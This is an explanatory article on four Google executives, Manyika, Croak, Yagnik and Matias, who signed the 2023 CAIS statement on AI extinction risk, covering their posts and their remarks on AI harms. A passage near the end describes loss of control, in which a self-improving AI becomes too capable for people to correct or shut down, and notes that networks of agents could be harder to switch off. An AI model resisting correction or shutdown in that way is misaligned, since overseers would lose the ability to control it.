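# Google and Alphabet executives who signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

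## The 2023 statement and its signatories from Google outside DeepMind

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023 with the names of several hundred scientists, executives and public figures. The full statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

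The heads of three leading AI companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Four people listed as vice president or higher in other parts of Google also signed: James Manyika, Marian Croak, Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias. News reports at the time described some of these four imprecisely and left out others, so CAIS's own list is the best evidence of who signed and under what title.

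The Center for AI Safety gives two aims in a short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*. One was to make it easier for people to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, which they can find difficult to do. The other was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take these risks seriously, so that each expert would know this and know that the others know it too. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private.

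According to Roose, CAIS first shared the sentence with a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The text then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it as individuals. The list gives each person's affiliation, but no company appears as a signatory. Four Google executives signed, but this does not make the statement a position of Google.

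### Why one sentence, and what it leaves out

David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Cambridge, proposed the one-sentence format. Researchers who agree that advanced AI could be very dangerous often disagree about how the danger would arise and what to do about it, and they would have had to settle those disputes before signing a longer text. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push a "menu of 30 potential interventions", because that dilutes the message.

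In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the letter and had rejected a voluntary pause. Two months later, executives from all three companies signed the one-sentence CAIS statement, which contained no specific request to their employers.

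The statement gives no probability of extinction and no date by which dangerous systems might exist or governments should act. It assumes that the risk is above zero and large enough to deserve attention, but someone who puts it at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in three could both sign in good faith. CAIS had future systems in mind. Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was claiming such dangers came from GPT-4 or ChatGPT, the OpenAI products that had set off much of the public debate.

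The statement also proposes no remedy. "Mitigating" could mean safety research inside a company, government licensing, an international inspectorate or a halt to development, so people who disagree about which of these to pursue could all sign. Altman favored an international agency modeled on the one that oversees nuclear energy, but his co-signatories did not endorse that plan by signing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the lack of a remedy on the day of publication, and also that the text does not describe the risks or assign responsibility for dealing with them.

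The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is weaker than many readers took it to be. The word "alongside" places extinction risk from AI in the same class of priorities as the other two, but does not mean that AI is as likely to kill people or as urgent. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger comparison, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's article likewise described a risk "on a par with" the others. There is no sign that the signatories agreed to the headline as well as the sentence they signed.

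A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as risks besides extinction that society has to address. This was partly a reply to critics who thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms.

### The Google names on the list

In May 2023 Sundar Pichai was chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Their main AI laboratory was Google DeepMind, which Google had formed the month before by merging the Brain team of Google Research with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. The rest of Google Research stayed outside the new laboratory, as did product divisions such as Google Cloud.

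CAIS verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact, according to its press release, so the list is unlikely to include impostors, at least among people this prominent. The table shows the four executives as they appear in an October 2024 copy of the list. CAIS sorts nearly all signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". SVP stands for senior vice president.

| Name as listed | Visible on 31 May 2023 | Title as listed | Category |
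|---|---|---|---|
| James Manyika | Yes | SVP, Research, Technology and Society, Google-Alphabet | AI Scientists |
| Marian Rogers Croak | Yes | VP Center for Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology, Google | Other Notable Figures |
| Jay Yagnik | No | VP AI, Research, Google-Alphabet | AI Scientists |
| Yossi Matias | No | VP Engineering and Research, Google | AI Scientists |

Manyika holds the highest rank of the four and is the only senior vice president from Google in that copy. "Responsible AI" in Croak's title is Google's name for its work on fairness, safety, privacy and accountability in AI products. All four titles include research or a research center, and none of the four ran sales, advertising or the company's finances.

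These titles date from around the time of signing. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed Manyika and Croak with the same titles. It also still listed Lila Ibrahim as chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, although Fortune (2026) describes her as the laboratory's chief AI readiness officer. The list is therefore good evidence of the posts signatories held when they signed, but not of their current posts.

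Eighteen other people in the October 2024 copy have a Google affiliation outside DeepMind. Seven of them are directors, heads or leads of some kind, and a casual reader could take several for senior executives:

- Tomas Pfister, Head of AI Research at Google Cloud
- Rif A. Saurous, Research Director at Google
- Jason Hickey, Head of Google Research Accra, the company's laboratory in Ghana
- Ricardo Prada, Director of AI User Experience at Google Research
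- Fergus Hurley, co-founder and general manager of Checks, a Google product that helps app developers comply with privacy rules
- Nia Castelly, co-founder and legal lead of Checks
- Thryn Shapira, AI Ethics Lead at Google Photos

The dividing line at vice president is a convention. It is easy to apply and is based on what the signatories told CAIS about themselves. However, companies hand out titles unevenly, and a head of research at Google Cloud may have more say over AI products than some vice presidents.

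Two of the remaining signatories, Ray Kurzweil and Rob Pike, are more famous than any of the executives. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is listed as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary", which is not a management post. Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, is listed as a retired Distinguished Engineer. The other nine are research scientists and engineers.

The list gives Max Jaderberg's position as Director of Machine Learning at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet owns but that is not part of Google. He is not in the group of four because he was a director.

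### Who had signed at publication

Manyika and Croak were on the list from the first day. The press release of 30 May lists Croak among the notable signatories, and news reports of the same date name Manyika. The Internet Archive's copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, saved on 31 May, lists both, along with three other people from Google outside DeepMind: Saurous and two research scientists, Nancy Chang and Kimin Lee.

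Yagnik and Matias do not appear in the visible part of that copy, which stops at a "Show More" button. Some names were probably hidden, because The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports 38 signatories from Google DeepMind and the visible list has 33. The two executives could in principle have been among the hidden names.

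The order of the list makes this unlikely. CAIS inserts new signatories among the existing names and has otherwise largely kept the original order. Bill Gates, for example, is missing from the copy of 31 May but is near the top in October 2024. Andrew Briggs, an Oxford physicist, and Jason Abaluck, a Yale economist, are next to each other in the earlier copy. In the later copy Matias is between them, shortly after Briggs and just before Abaluck. The names around Yagnik in 2024 also include several that were missing in 2023, while the older names on either side were already on the list. CAIS almost certainly added both men after 31 May 2023 and before the end of October 2024.

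It is harder to establish when they signed. CAIS warns on its page that there may be a small delay before a signature appears, so either man could have signed in the first days and waited for verification. He could also have signed months later, after seeing how the public and his employer reacted to the first signatures. The two copies of the list don't show which happened, so the gap supports few conclusions.

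### Who did not sign

The Washington Post article called Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, "notably absent" on the day of publication. Pichai is also missing from the October 2024 copy of the list, as is Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of its best-known AI researchers. That copy ends in a "Show More" button and may be incomplete, so neither absence is certain.

The conclusion that Pichai did not sign is safer than the same conclusion about Dean. CAIS put Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, among the first ten names when it added them, and it would surely have given the head of Google a similar place. Pichai is not among the leading names in the January 2026 copy either. A late signature from him would also have made news. The same reasoning is weaker for Dean, because CAIS did not always move prominent late signatories to the top. It placed Yagnik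 and Matias, both vice presidents, well down the list among professors and policy researchers. Dean probably did not sign, but a fuller copy of the list could show otherwise.

Confirming that neither man signed would still reveal little about their views. The statement passed from person to person through the laboratories, and no public record shows whom CAIS or its supporters asked to sign. A chief executive may also decline to sign an open letter for reasons unrelated to its content, since readers would take his signature as the company's.

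### How the press described the signatories

Press coverage on 30 May made it hard to tell which Google executives had signed. Time called Manyika "a vice president at Google", a lower rank than the one on the list. The Washington Post described him and Hassabis as "two of Google's most senior AI executives", which is fair as to rank but does not distinguish Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, from Manyika, who worked outside it.

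O'Brien's report for the Associated Press named Hassabis but not the "two Google executives who lead its AI policy efforts" it also mentioned. They must be Manyika and Croak, since no other visible signatory from Google outside DeepMind ranked above research director at that point. "AI policy" is a loose description of their jobs, because Manyika's listed title covers research, technology and society, and Croak's covers a center for Responsible AI and human-centered technology.

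CAIS's press release added to the confusion over Croak. It mentions executives from Google and Google DeepMind as separate groups, but identifies Croak only as the inventor of voice over internet protocol, the technology that carries phone calls over the internet, and omits her post at Google. Yagnik and Matias do not appear in any of these accounts, as one would expect if CAIS added their names after the reporters had filed their stories.

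## James Manyika's role and his views on AI risk

James Manyika, the highest-ranking of the four executives, trained as an AI researcher and then spent much of his career studying how technology changes economies. Since joining Google in 2022, he has argued that companies and governments should pursue AI's benefits and manage its risks together, and that the technology needs regulation. He later added that going without AI can also be a risk. He has said much less about extinction, and made his clearest remarks on it in autumn 2026, more than three years after he signed the statement.

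### Career and public posts

Manyika wrote his undergraduate thesis at the University of Zimbabwe on artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. He told the journalist Casey Newton that a visiting researcher from Geoffrey Hinton's circle in Canada had suggested the subject (*Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, Platformer, May 2026). He then did a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford. Neural networks were so out of favor there that his advisers told him not to mention them, according to a 2023 Washington Post profile by Gerrit De Vynck.

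After working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Manyika joined the consulting firm McKinsey and became chairman of its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. A biography from those years, Aspen Ideas Festival's *James Manyika*, also lists him as a DeepMind fellow and vice chair of President Obama's Global Development Council.

Manyika joined Google in January 2022 as its first senior vice president of technology and society, reporting to Sundar Pichai. In April 2023, Demis Hassabis took charge of the company's core AI research. De Vynck reports that Manyika took over the rest of the research division, including its work on health care, climate change, quantum computing and AI responsibility. When he signed the statement a month later, he therefore ran a large part of Google's research, but Hassabis led the work on its most advanced models. Manyika has since taken on Google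 Labs as well, which builds experimental AI products. Noema's *James Manyika* gives his current title as president of Research, Labs, Technology & Society.

Manyika was also vice chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government under President Biden, and co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

Part of Manyika's job is to explain Google to outsiders. Kent Walker, who runs the company's lobbying and legal teams, told De Vynck that Manyika had been "a very thoughtful external spokesperson for us". Manyika has played this down, saying at a Chatham House event that a colleague led public affairs and that he only dabbled in government relations. Even so, he made most of his remarks on AI risk in interviews as a Google executive, so they are weaker evidence of his private opinion than the same remarks from an independent researcher would be.

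### Remarks before and after signing

In December 2022, six months before the statement and days after the release of ChatGPT, Manyika said at a Fortune conference that AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". The examples Robison (2022) reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* were effects on the labor market, systems that do not work as expected and deliberate misuse; extinction was not among them. Manyika also said that he and many of his peers would welcome regulation, because someone has to decide when it is appropriate to use these systems and how to release them.

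In May 2023, two weeks before the statement came out, Manyika emphasized the benefits of AI in an interview for Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023) and spoke of the "collective effort" needed to reduce the risks. That month he also had the task of presenting the downsides of AI at Google's annual developer conference, where he defended the company's AI motto, "bold and responsible". He admitted a "natural tension" between the two words, but argued that a company can only stay bold in the long run if it acts responsibly from the start.

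The motto came out of months of discussion among a small group of executives. De Vynck names Manyika, Pichai, Hassabis, Marian Croak and Jeff Dean. They agreed on the company's approach to AI, but only three of the five signed the extinction statement. Pichai did not sign, and Dean probably did not.

De Vynck interviewed Manyika shortly after the signing. Manyika called AI "an amazing, powerful, transformational technology" and acknowledged that "bad things could happen". The news site Futurism called this a "convenient and ultimately meaningless position" that left almost any outcome open. The criticism is fair to the phrase, but four words from a long conversation are a poor guide to his views. Manyika was more concrete elsewhere in the profile. He grew up in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) under a white minority government that excluded the Black majority from power, and he asked what such a government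 could have done with facial recognition.

Other critics in the profile objected to Google's conduct. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the effects of technology, said that large companies were calling for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight". Manyika replied that Google released products only when they were ready. He said it had launched its chatbot Bard on an older model with extra training and adjustment, and had held back a more powerful but unproven one. De Vynck pointed out that Bard still often made up information. This dispute was about harm from products already released, and neither side's argument depended on whether AI might cause human extinction.

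### The UN report and missed use

At the UN, Manyika helped lead the work on *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body's report on how countries should govern AI together. The body consulted more than 190 countries. He told Newton that most of them agreed on a few basic principles: AI should rest on human rights and international law, governments should consider both its possibilities and its harms, and everyone should be able to take part in developing and using it.

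When Newton asked in 2026 whether the world had made progress since, Manyika replied, "We haven't made much progress." He said the difficulty was putting the principles into practice. The principles are also broad enough that a country could accept them all without limiting any AI system, which may be why agreement came so easily.

Manyika also still uses an argument from the discussions, that one risk of AI is "missed use", the harm done when people who could benefit from AI go without it. The body's members had expected to list misapplication and misuse among the risks, but many of them, especially those from poorer countries, insisted on adding missed use. Manyika says the recommendations included the idea.

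Manyika explains this with a question, "compared to what?" Someone in San Francisco with access to Stanford's hospital may reasonably find an AI system worse than the available doctors. But access to specialists varies, even within the United States, where by his account some counties have ten times as many oncologists as others and some lack certain kinds of expertise altogether. For a patient in a county without the right specialist, the alternative to an imperfect AI system may be no specialist at all. He would likewise compare driverless cars with ordinary human drivers.

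This is a good argument against holding every AI tool to the standard of the best human expert. If a regulator kept a cancer-screening system off the market until it matched Stanford's doctors, it would protect patients near Stanford, who hardly need the system, at the expense of patients elsewhere who do. The argument also suits Google, which gains when more people use AI, so there is reason to check the claims made for particular products. But if Manyika's account is right, the idea did not start with Google.

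*Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Manyika described people in poorer countries as "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than people in the West. The uses of AI he cited in September 2026 included tools for diagnosing tuberculosis, tested in Zambia and India.

Missed use has little bearing on extinction, at least in the cases Manyika describes. When a screening tool gives a wrong result, the patient may die, but doctors can find the fault and correct it for the next patient, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. The risk of extinction would also fall on people who had never used AI and had no say in accepting it. Most of the tools he praises are specialized systems for tasks such as reading scans or forecasting floods, so a government could restrict the most powerful general models without restricting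 those tools.

The argument would bear on extinction if restricting the most powerful models also delayed cures or other large benefits. A pause would then lead to deaths, and its supporters would also have to answer "compared to what?", which would require an estimate of the probability of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction equals eight million expected deaths, leaving future generations aside. Suppose a year's pause caused one million deaths by delaying treatments. It would be worthwhile if it removed the whole risk, but not if it removed only a tenth of it, which would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Manyika did not attempt this kind of calculation with Newton, and he presented missed use as a point about access to expertise.

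### His case against mass job loss

Most of the Platformer interview was about work, which Manyika has studied for far longer than he has been at Google. At McKinsey he co-wrote *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a report on automation. According to Newton's summary, the institute found during that period that about half of all tasks could be automated, but only about 10% of whole occupations.

Manyika said that AI could reliably carry out tasks of perhaps 30 seconds or a minute in 2017, and that by May 2026 it could do some that lasted more than four hours. But the share of occupations in which about 90% of the tasks are automatable had barely changed, he said, and was still under 10%. By his count, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks between 850 and 1,000 occupations, so fewer than about 100 meet that threshold.

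He attributes this to the way tasks within a job depend on each other. If an employee has to do two tasks together and AI can handle only one, the work still goes at the speed of the other. He says labor economists mostly disagree about whether full automation will reach 2–3% or 9–10% of occupations in the next decade. He expects some jobs to disappear, others to grow and many more to change, as the work of bank tellers has since 1970.

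Newton cited two much darker forecasts: Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had said that all white-collar work would be automatable within 18 months, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted very high unemployment. "Let's take the bet," Manyika said. He said some people had claimed two years earlier that half of all jobs would be gone in two years, and he would bet against anyone who made the same prediction now. At the end of the interview, Newton restated the claim as less than 10% of jobs being automated away in the coming year, and Manyika again offered to bet.

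Neither man set a stake or said how to measure the result, so the bet was more a show of confidence than a wager. It also would not have tested Suleyman's forecast, because work can become automatable long before employers lay off the people who do it. Manyika's own argument relies on that delay.

Many jobs could be lost even if his figure for occupations is right. Occupations vary greatly in size, so 10% of them could employ far more or far fewer than 10% of workers. Employers can also cut staff without fully automating any job. If AI takes over half the work of ten accountants, five accountants can do the rest, unless customers start to want more accounting. Manyika replied that demand often does grow. Companies still want far more software than programmers have been able to write, for example, and he said that demand for developers was rising. He accepted that demand is limited in other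 fields and that jobs there will be lost.

He was skeptical of evidence that the job losses had already begun. One well-known paper found sharp declines in hiring for entry-level jobs, but as he recalled, the declines started around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. He attributed most of the drop to monetary policy and the aftermath of the COVID-19 pandemic. He worried about how workers would get through the transition. The United States had lost only about four million jobs to competition from China, he said, yet the government had done far too little for the people and towns affected.

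When Manyika accused people in the AI field of "scaring everybody", he was talking about predictions that AI would wipe out half of all jobs, a fear he called unfounded. The remark doesn't contradict the statement he signed. The word "doomers" in the headline could suggest that he was dismissing warnings of extinction, but the full headline ends with "and jobs".

Manyika also told Newton that he changes his emphasis depending on whom he is talking to. Among doomers he finds himself describing the exciting possibilities, and among enthusiasts he brings up the risks. The balance of his hopeful and worried remarks may therefore reflect his audiences as much as his beliefs. In Scientific American's *James Manyika*, a June 2026 interview about the state of American science, he talked almost entirely about progress, such as flood forecasts that cover more than two billion people.

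### Loss of control and existential risk

In September 2026 Manyika signed a more specific warning when Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, with him, Hassabis and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as directors. The institute publishes essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the directors' launch essay defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Today's systems fall short of that, they wrote, but "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their list of dangers, which includes cyberattacks and biological risks as current concerns, as well as "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems".

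Loss of control is one of the main ways researchers think AI could cause human extinction. An AI system that improves itself might become too capable for people to correct or shut down, and might then pursue goals incompatible with human survival. In the passage Constantin quotes, the three directors did not go as far as predicting extinction, but they mentioned loss of control, which the 2023 statement does not. They wrote the essay together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the wording is Manyika's. The DeepMind Institute says its essays "should not be read as Google's official view".

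The definition of AGI was stricter than one he had used the year before. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, published in Noema in April 2025, he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, wrote that AGI "may already be here", meaning that models could handle a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also described intelligence as fundamentally social.

The two men developed that second idea in an essay for the new institute. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) proposes that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which Manyika did not co-write, had made a similar case in March. It called the traditional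 picture of a single giant mind that makes itself ever more intelligent "almost certainly wrong".

Many accounts of AI catastrophe start from that picture, so the idea affects where people would look for danger. Neely (2026), an Australian governance consultant, writes in the commentary *Agent networks* that Bratton and his co-authors place the intelligence of such a network more in the rules and feedback that connect its members than in any single agent. If they are right, a company could test each of its models, find them all safe, and still miss a danger that appears only when thousands of them work together. Neely concludes that someone must answer for the whole system as well as for the models in it. A society of agents is not obviously easier to control than a single powerful system, and it could be harder to switch off.

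Manyika spoke most directly about AI risk in an interview with Bloomberg. Kanchwala (2026) reported his remarks on 5 October in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*, an article in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Manyika said that "the dangers have always been real" and that where there is "any risk of existential crises occurring, you have to take that seriously". He also said that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities."

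These quotations are secondhand and need some caution. A passage on jobs in Kanchwala's article exactly matches what Manyika told Platformer in May, so the article seems to combine several interviews, and it may not always be clear which interview a remark came from. But the remarks on existential risk fit what he and his fellow directors had published three weeks earlier. Legg had also said nearly the same thing at the institute's launch, when he told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, so this may be a position the directors share.

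Taken literally, Manyika's position would require a company to slow down if its models became more capable than its safety methods could handle, until the methods caught up. He did not say how anyone would recognize that point, or whether Google had ever come close to it. Legg was a little more specific and called Amodei's proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models "worth considering". Kanchwala quotes nothing comparable from Manyika, who said that the real race was "to get it right".

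Manyika does not explain in any of these interviews and essays why he signed the 2023 statement, or give a probability or date for a catastrophe. Even De Vynck's profile, which appeared soon after he signed and mentions the signature, gives no reason for it. He comes closest to giving one when he says that any existential risk deserves to be taken seriously. That belief could explain how he signed the statement and kept promoting AI in good conscience, though he made the remark more than three years after signing.

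## Marian Croak, Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias: their roles and remarks on AI risk

Marian Croak was the only one of the four executives whose job in May 2023 was mainly to study and reduce harm from AI. In interviews and posts she has discussed bias, unfair treatment and unreliable systems. Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias held broader research and engineering roles.

### How Croak came to lead responsible AI research

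Croak has a doctorate in social psychology and quantitative analysis and joined Bell Labs in 1982. She and her team helped pioneer phone calls over internet protocols, and she later led work to make such calls reliable, according to NCWIT (2026), a US nonprofit that promotes women in computing. She holds more than 200 patents, nearly half on this technology. By the end of her career at AT&T she oversaw more than 2,000 engineers and computer scientists. In 2014 she moved to Google, where her projects included the reliability of its systems and public Wi-Fi on India's railroads.

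Croak's move into responsible AI followed a staff crisis. In early December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said the company had fired her by email. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Grant and Bass (2021) report in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that the conflict was over a research paper critical of Google's technology. Executives had demanded that Gebru retract it or remove the names of its Google authors.

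A few days later Croak moderated a meeting about the dispute, in which researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network faced Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, and Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed Gebru. Later that month a group of AI researchers sent management a list of demands, including leadership changes. In January 2021 Google locked Margaret Mitchell, the Ethical AI team's other leader, out of its corporate network.

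On 18 February 2021 Google put Croak in charge of a new center for responsible AI within Google Research. She took over the Ethical AI team, other fairness researchers, and engineers who built fairness tools. Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers, but Croak reported to Dean, so they still worked under one of the two managers they had faced in December. Mitchell was still locked out when Croak took over and was fired soon afterwards. Gizmodo later wrote that the firings had brought Google "fierce blowback" from critics.

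Croak said in a Google blog interview, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021), that most institutions had only had AI principles for about five years, and that people disagreed sharply about what the principles meant. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. She wanted the argument to become "more diplomatic", and compared it with her work on internet calls, where fast-moving internet specialists had clashed with more methodical colleagues before the two groups learned to work together.

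The comparison is limited because the telephone engineers disagreed about how to build something and could check whether the calls went through, while researchers who disagree about the meaning of fairness have no such test. Gebru's dispute was also partly about whether Google's employees could publish criticism of its technology, and a more diplomatic conversation would not have settled who had the final say.

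### The center's work and the harms Croak names

*Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) reports that by March 2022 Croak's center and its sister team, Responsible Innovation, led by Jen Gennai, together had more than 200 people. Croak's center did technical research, which meant studying AI systems, building tools and working with product teams, while Gennai's team handled operations and governance. The research role did not in itself give Croak's center the authority to stop a launch.

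Croak (2023) gives the fullest account of this work in a post for the series *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, written four months before the statement. The post begins with models that perform well under training conditions but fail in new ones because they have learned a coincidence in the data instead of what matters. For example, a model meant to diagnose disease may rely on a patient's age as a shortcut.

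Much of the post is about unfair treatment. A program that flags toxic comments might accept the sentence "I am a man" but flag "I am a lesbian". To correct such errors, the center released a software library that developers use to train a model on pairs of sentences that differ only in an identity word, penalizing the model when it scores the two differently. The center also worked with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk to release a ten-shade skin tone scale. Google began adding the scale to its products because image technology often represented people of color poorly. Another of the center's methods cut unexpected shocking results in Google Search by 30%.

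Some of the work dealt with large general models. The center helped document and test PaLM, then one of Google's most powerful language models, and analyzed its likely effects on society. Its researchers also tried to trace language models' behavior back to their training data. For 2023, Croak planned to develop better ways to "discover unknown failures" and explain how models behave.

Croak named other harms with colleagues. Early in 2023 she, Manyika, Dean, Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai put their names to Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, a paper on the company's approach to AI. They listed nine kinds of risk:

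- AI that does not perform as intended
- improper use of data
- unsafe deployment, such as releasing a system too early
- misuse by developers or users
- bias and discrimination
- cybersecurity risks
- misinformation and other false output
- AI that appears to have abilities it lacks
- inequality and other economic harm, including in labor markets

The list includes neither extinction nor loss of control, but this is poor evidence that Croak dismissed extinction risk at the time. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement a few months later, and the head of Google's main AI laboratory is unlikely to have first taken the danger seriously in those months. The five probably kept to risks that suited a company paper about products. The paper also shows that Google wanted to present its caution as efforts that "help shape but don't slow down innovation" that benefits people.

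Croak struck a similar balance at a Google event in November 2022. In a passage about the caution Google's executives expressed there, Axios' *Unleash all this creativity* (2022) quotes her as saying that AI "can have immense social benefits".

Some researchers argue that present harms and extreme risks belong in one research program because the same methods help with both. Croak's center offers some support for this view. A model that behaves well in training but badly elsewhere is a problem in a medical tool, and would be far more dangerous in a system powerful enough to resist correction. Research that explains a model's behavior could help in either case. But Croak does not make this argument in her post or in the 2021 interview, and her signature is her only known public statement on extinction.

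Croak is still at Google, but her current duties are not entirely clear. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees in April 2024 that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, closer to where the company builds its models. He did not mention Croak. In June 2026, NCWIT (2026) called her vice president of human-centered AI and foundational machine learning in an account of its summit. That title would fit a post in Google Research, where Pichai had left foundational machine learning. In August 2026, TIME's *Marian Croak* (2026) gave her title as vice president of responsible AI and human-centered technology, much as in 2023.

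In the TIME profile, Croak criticizes developers for relying heavily on technical benchmarks and speed to compare AI models. She would also measure user sentiment, cultural intelligence and lasting value. She says research into these measures already feeds into Google's models, and she wants the rest of the industry to adopt them. She also says AI should "not default to automation" but assist people and leave room for their judgment. Her argument about how much work people should hand over to machines is based on usefulness and social life, not human survival.

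### Jay Yagnik

Yagnik's Google Research biography, *Jay Yagnik*, describes him as leading "large parts of Google AI". He has led research on machine learning, computer vision, video understanding and quantum AI, and has worked on products including Google Photos, YouTube, Search and Maps. Another of his fields is privacy-preserving machine learning, which aims to prevent a possible harm by letting models learn from people's data without exposing it.

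"Large parts" is too vague to show which teams Yagnik controlled in May 2023, a month after Hassabis took charge of Google's core AI research. Yagnik's current post is also uncertain. MIT Technology Review's 2024 conference biography, *Jay Yagnik*, gives his title as vice president and engineering fellow. The biography on Google's site has the same wording but is undated, so it is weak evidence that he still holds the post in late 2026.

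Yagnik was hopeful about AI when he announced a new Google laboratory in Bangalore in September 2019. His announcement, *Google Research India* (Yagnik, 2019), placed AI in a line of useful inventions that began with the printing press. He thought India could lead in applying AI to large problems, and cited systems there that detected diabetic eye disease, improved flood forecasts and taught children to read.

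Three months later he gave a public talk and an interview at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), where he had studied. The introduction to IISc's *What is AI Good For?* (2020) lists the ethics of AI and "the apocalyptic notions often associated with the predicted disruption" among the interview's subjects. Yagnik had therefore discussed the idea of an AI catastrophe in public more than three years before the statement. But the phrase is the interviewer's and doesn't show that Yagnik shared the fear. It may also refer to upheaval in jobs and daily life rather than human extinction.

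### Yossi Matias

Matias has the larger research post today. He spent more than a decade in the leadership of Google Search and was the founding head of the company's center in Israel, according to one version of Google Research's page *Yossi Matias*. By April 2024 he was leading Google Research under Manyika, and the current version of the page still lists him as the head. That version is undated, but it mentions AI Co-Scientist and Earth AI, which Google introduced in 2025.

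His title on the signatory list does not include his role as head of Google Research. This is weak evidence that he signed before he got the job, since he may have given the Center for AI Safety a shorter description.

Pichai's 2024 reorganization narrowed what the head of Google Research controls. The responsible AI teams and teams that built AI models moved to Google DeepMind. Google Research kept computing systems (including quantum computing), foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society. If loss of control over AI comes from the most capable general models, most of Google's direct work on preventing it now falls outside Matias's division.

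His official biography makes the case for AI by citing practical results in health, education, environmental forecasting and science. An older example is flood forecasting, which Google was providing in more than 20 countries by early 2023, according to the paper that Croak and Manyika signed. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes a newer and more ambitious example, AI Co-Scientist, as a group of specialized AI agents that propose, evaluate and refine scientific hypotheses. Researchers have used it to study antimicrobial resistance, plant immunity and liver fibrosis.

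Unlike the specialized tools in Manyika's argument about missed use, Co-Scientist runs on Gemini, Google's main general model, so limiting such models could slow the research it supports. A system that helps scientists understand dangerous microbes might also help someone trying to make them more dangerous, a risk that flood forecasts do not raise.

Matias's division also works on misinformation, specifically false statements by AI systems. Google Research (2025) says its research on the accuracy of language models dates back to 2021 and helped make Gemini 3 the company's most factual model yet. It also says "users can be confident" that products such as the Gemini app give answers grounded in knowledge of the world, citing leading scores on public tests of factual accuracy. A model with the best score can still make mistakes, so answers that matter are still worth checking.

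These pages describe the work of Matias's division and don't give his own account of AI's dangers. Neither his company biography nor Pichai's memo is evidence of what he thinks about extinction.

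## What the signatures show about the executives' concern

None of the four executives is known to have explained why they signed the 2023 statement, so other people have suggested motives for the signatories as a group. CAIS describes the statement as a sincere warning. Critics in 2023 suspected that the signatories wanted publicity or were trying to shape regulation. The executives may also have agreed with the statement and signed it because they had very little to lose by agreeing.

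### A private worry made public

*Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, says CAIS hoped to make severe risks easier to talk about and to bring extinction risk into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. On this account, the executives were already worried, and signing let them admit it alongside hundreds of others.

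Signing was voluntary, so an executive who found the idea of extinction absurd could have stayed off the list, as nearly all of Google's vice presidents did. The four who signed put their names and job titles under a sentence about their employer's most important technology causing human extinction. Their signatures are good evidence that each of them thought the risk deserved attention, but not of how large they thought it was.

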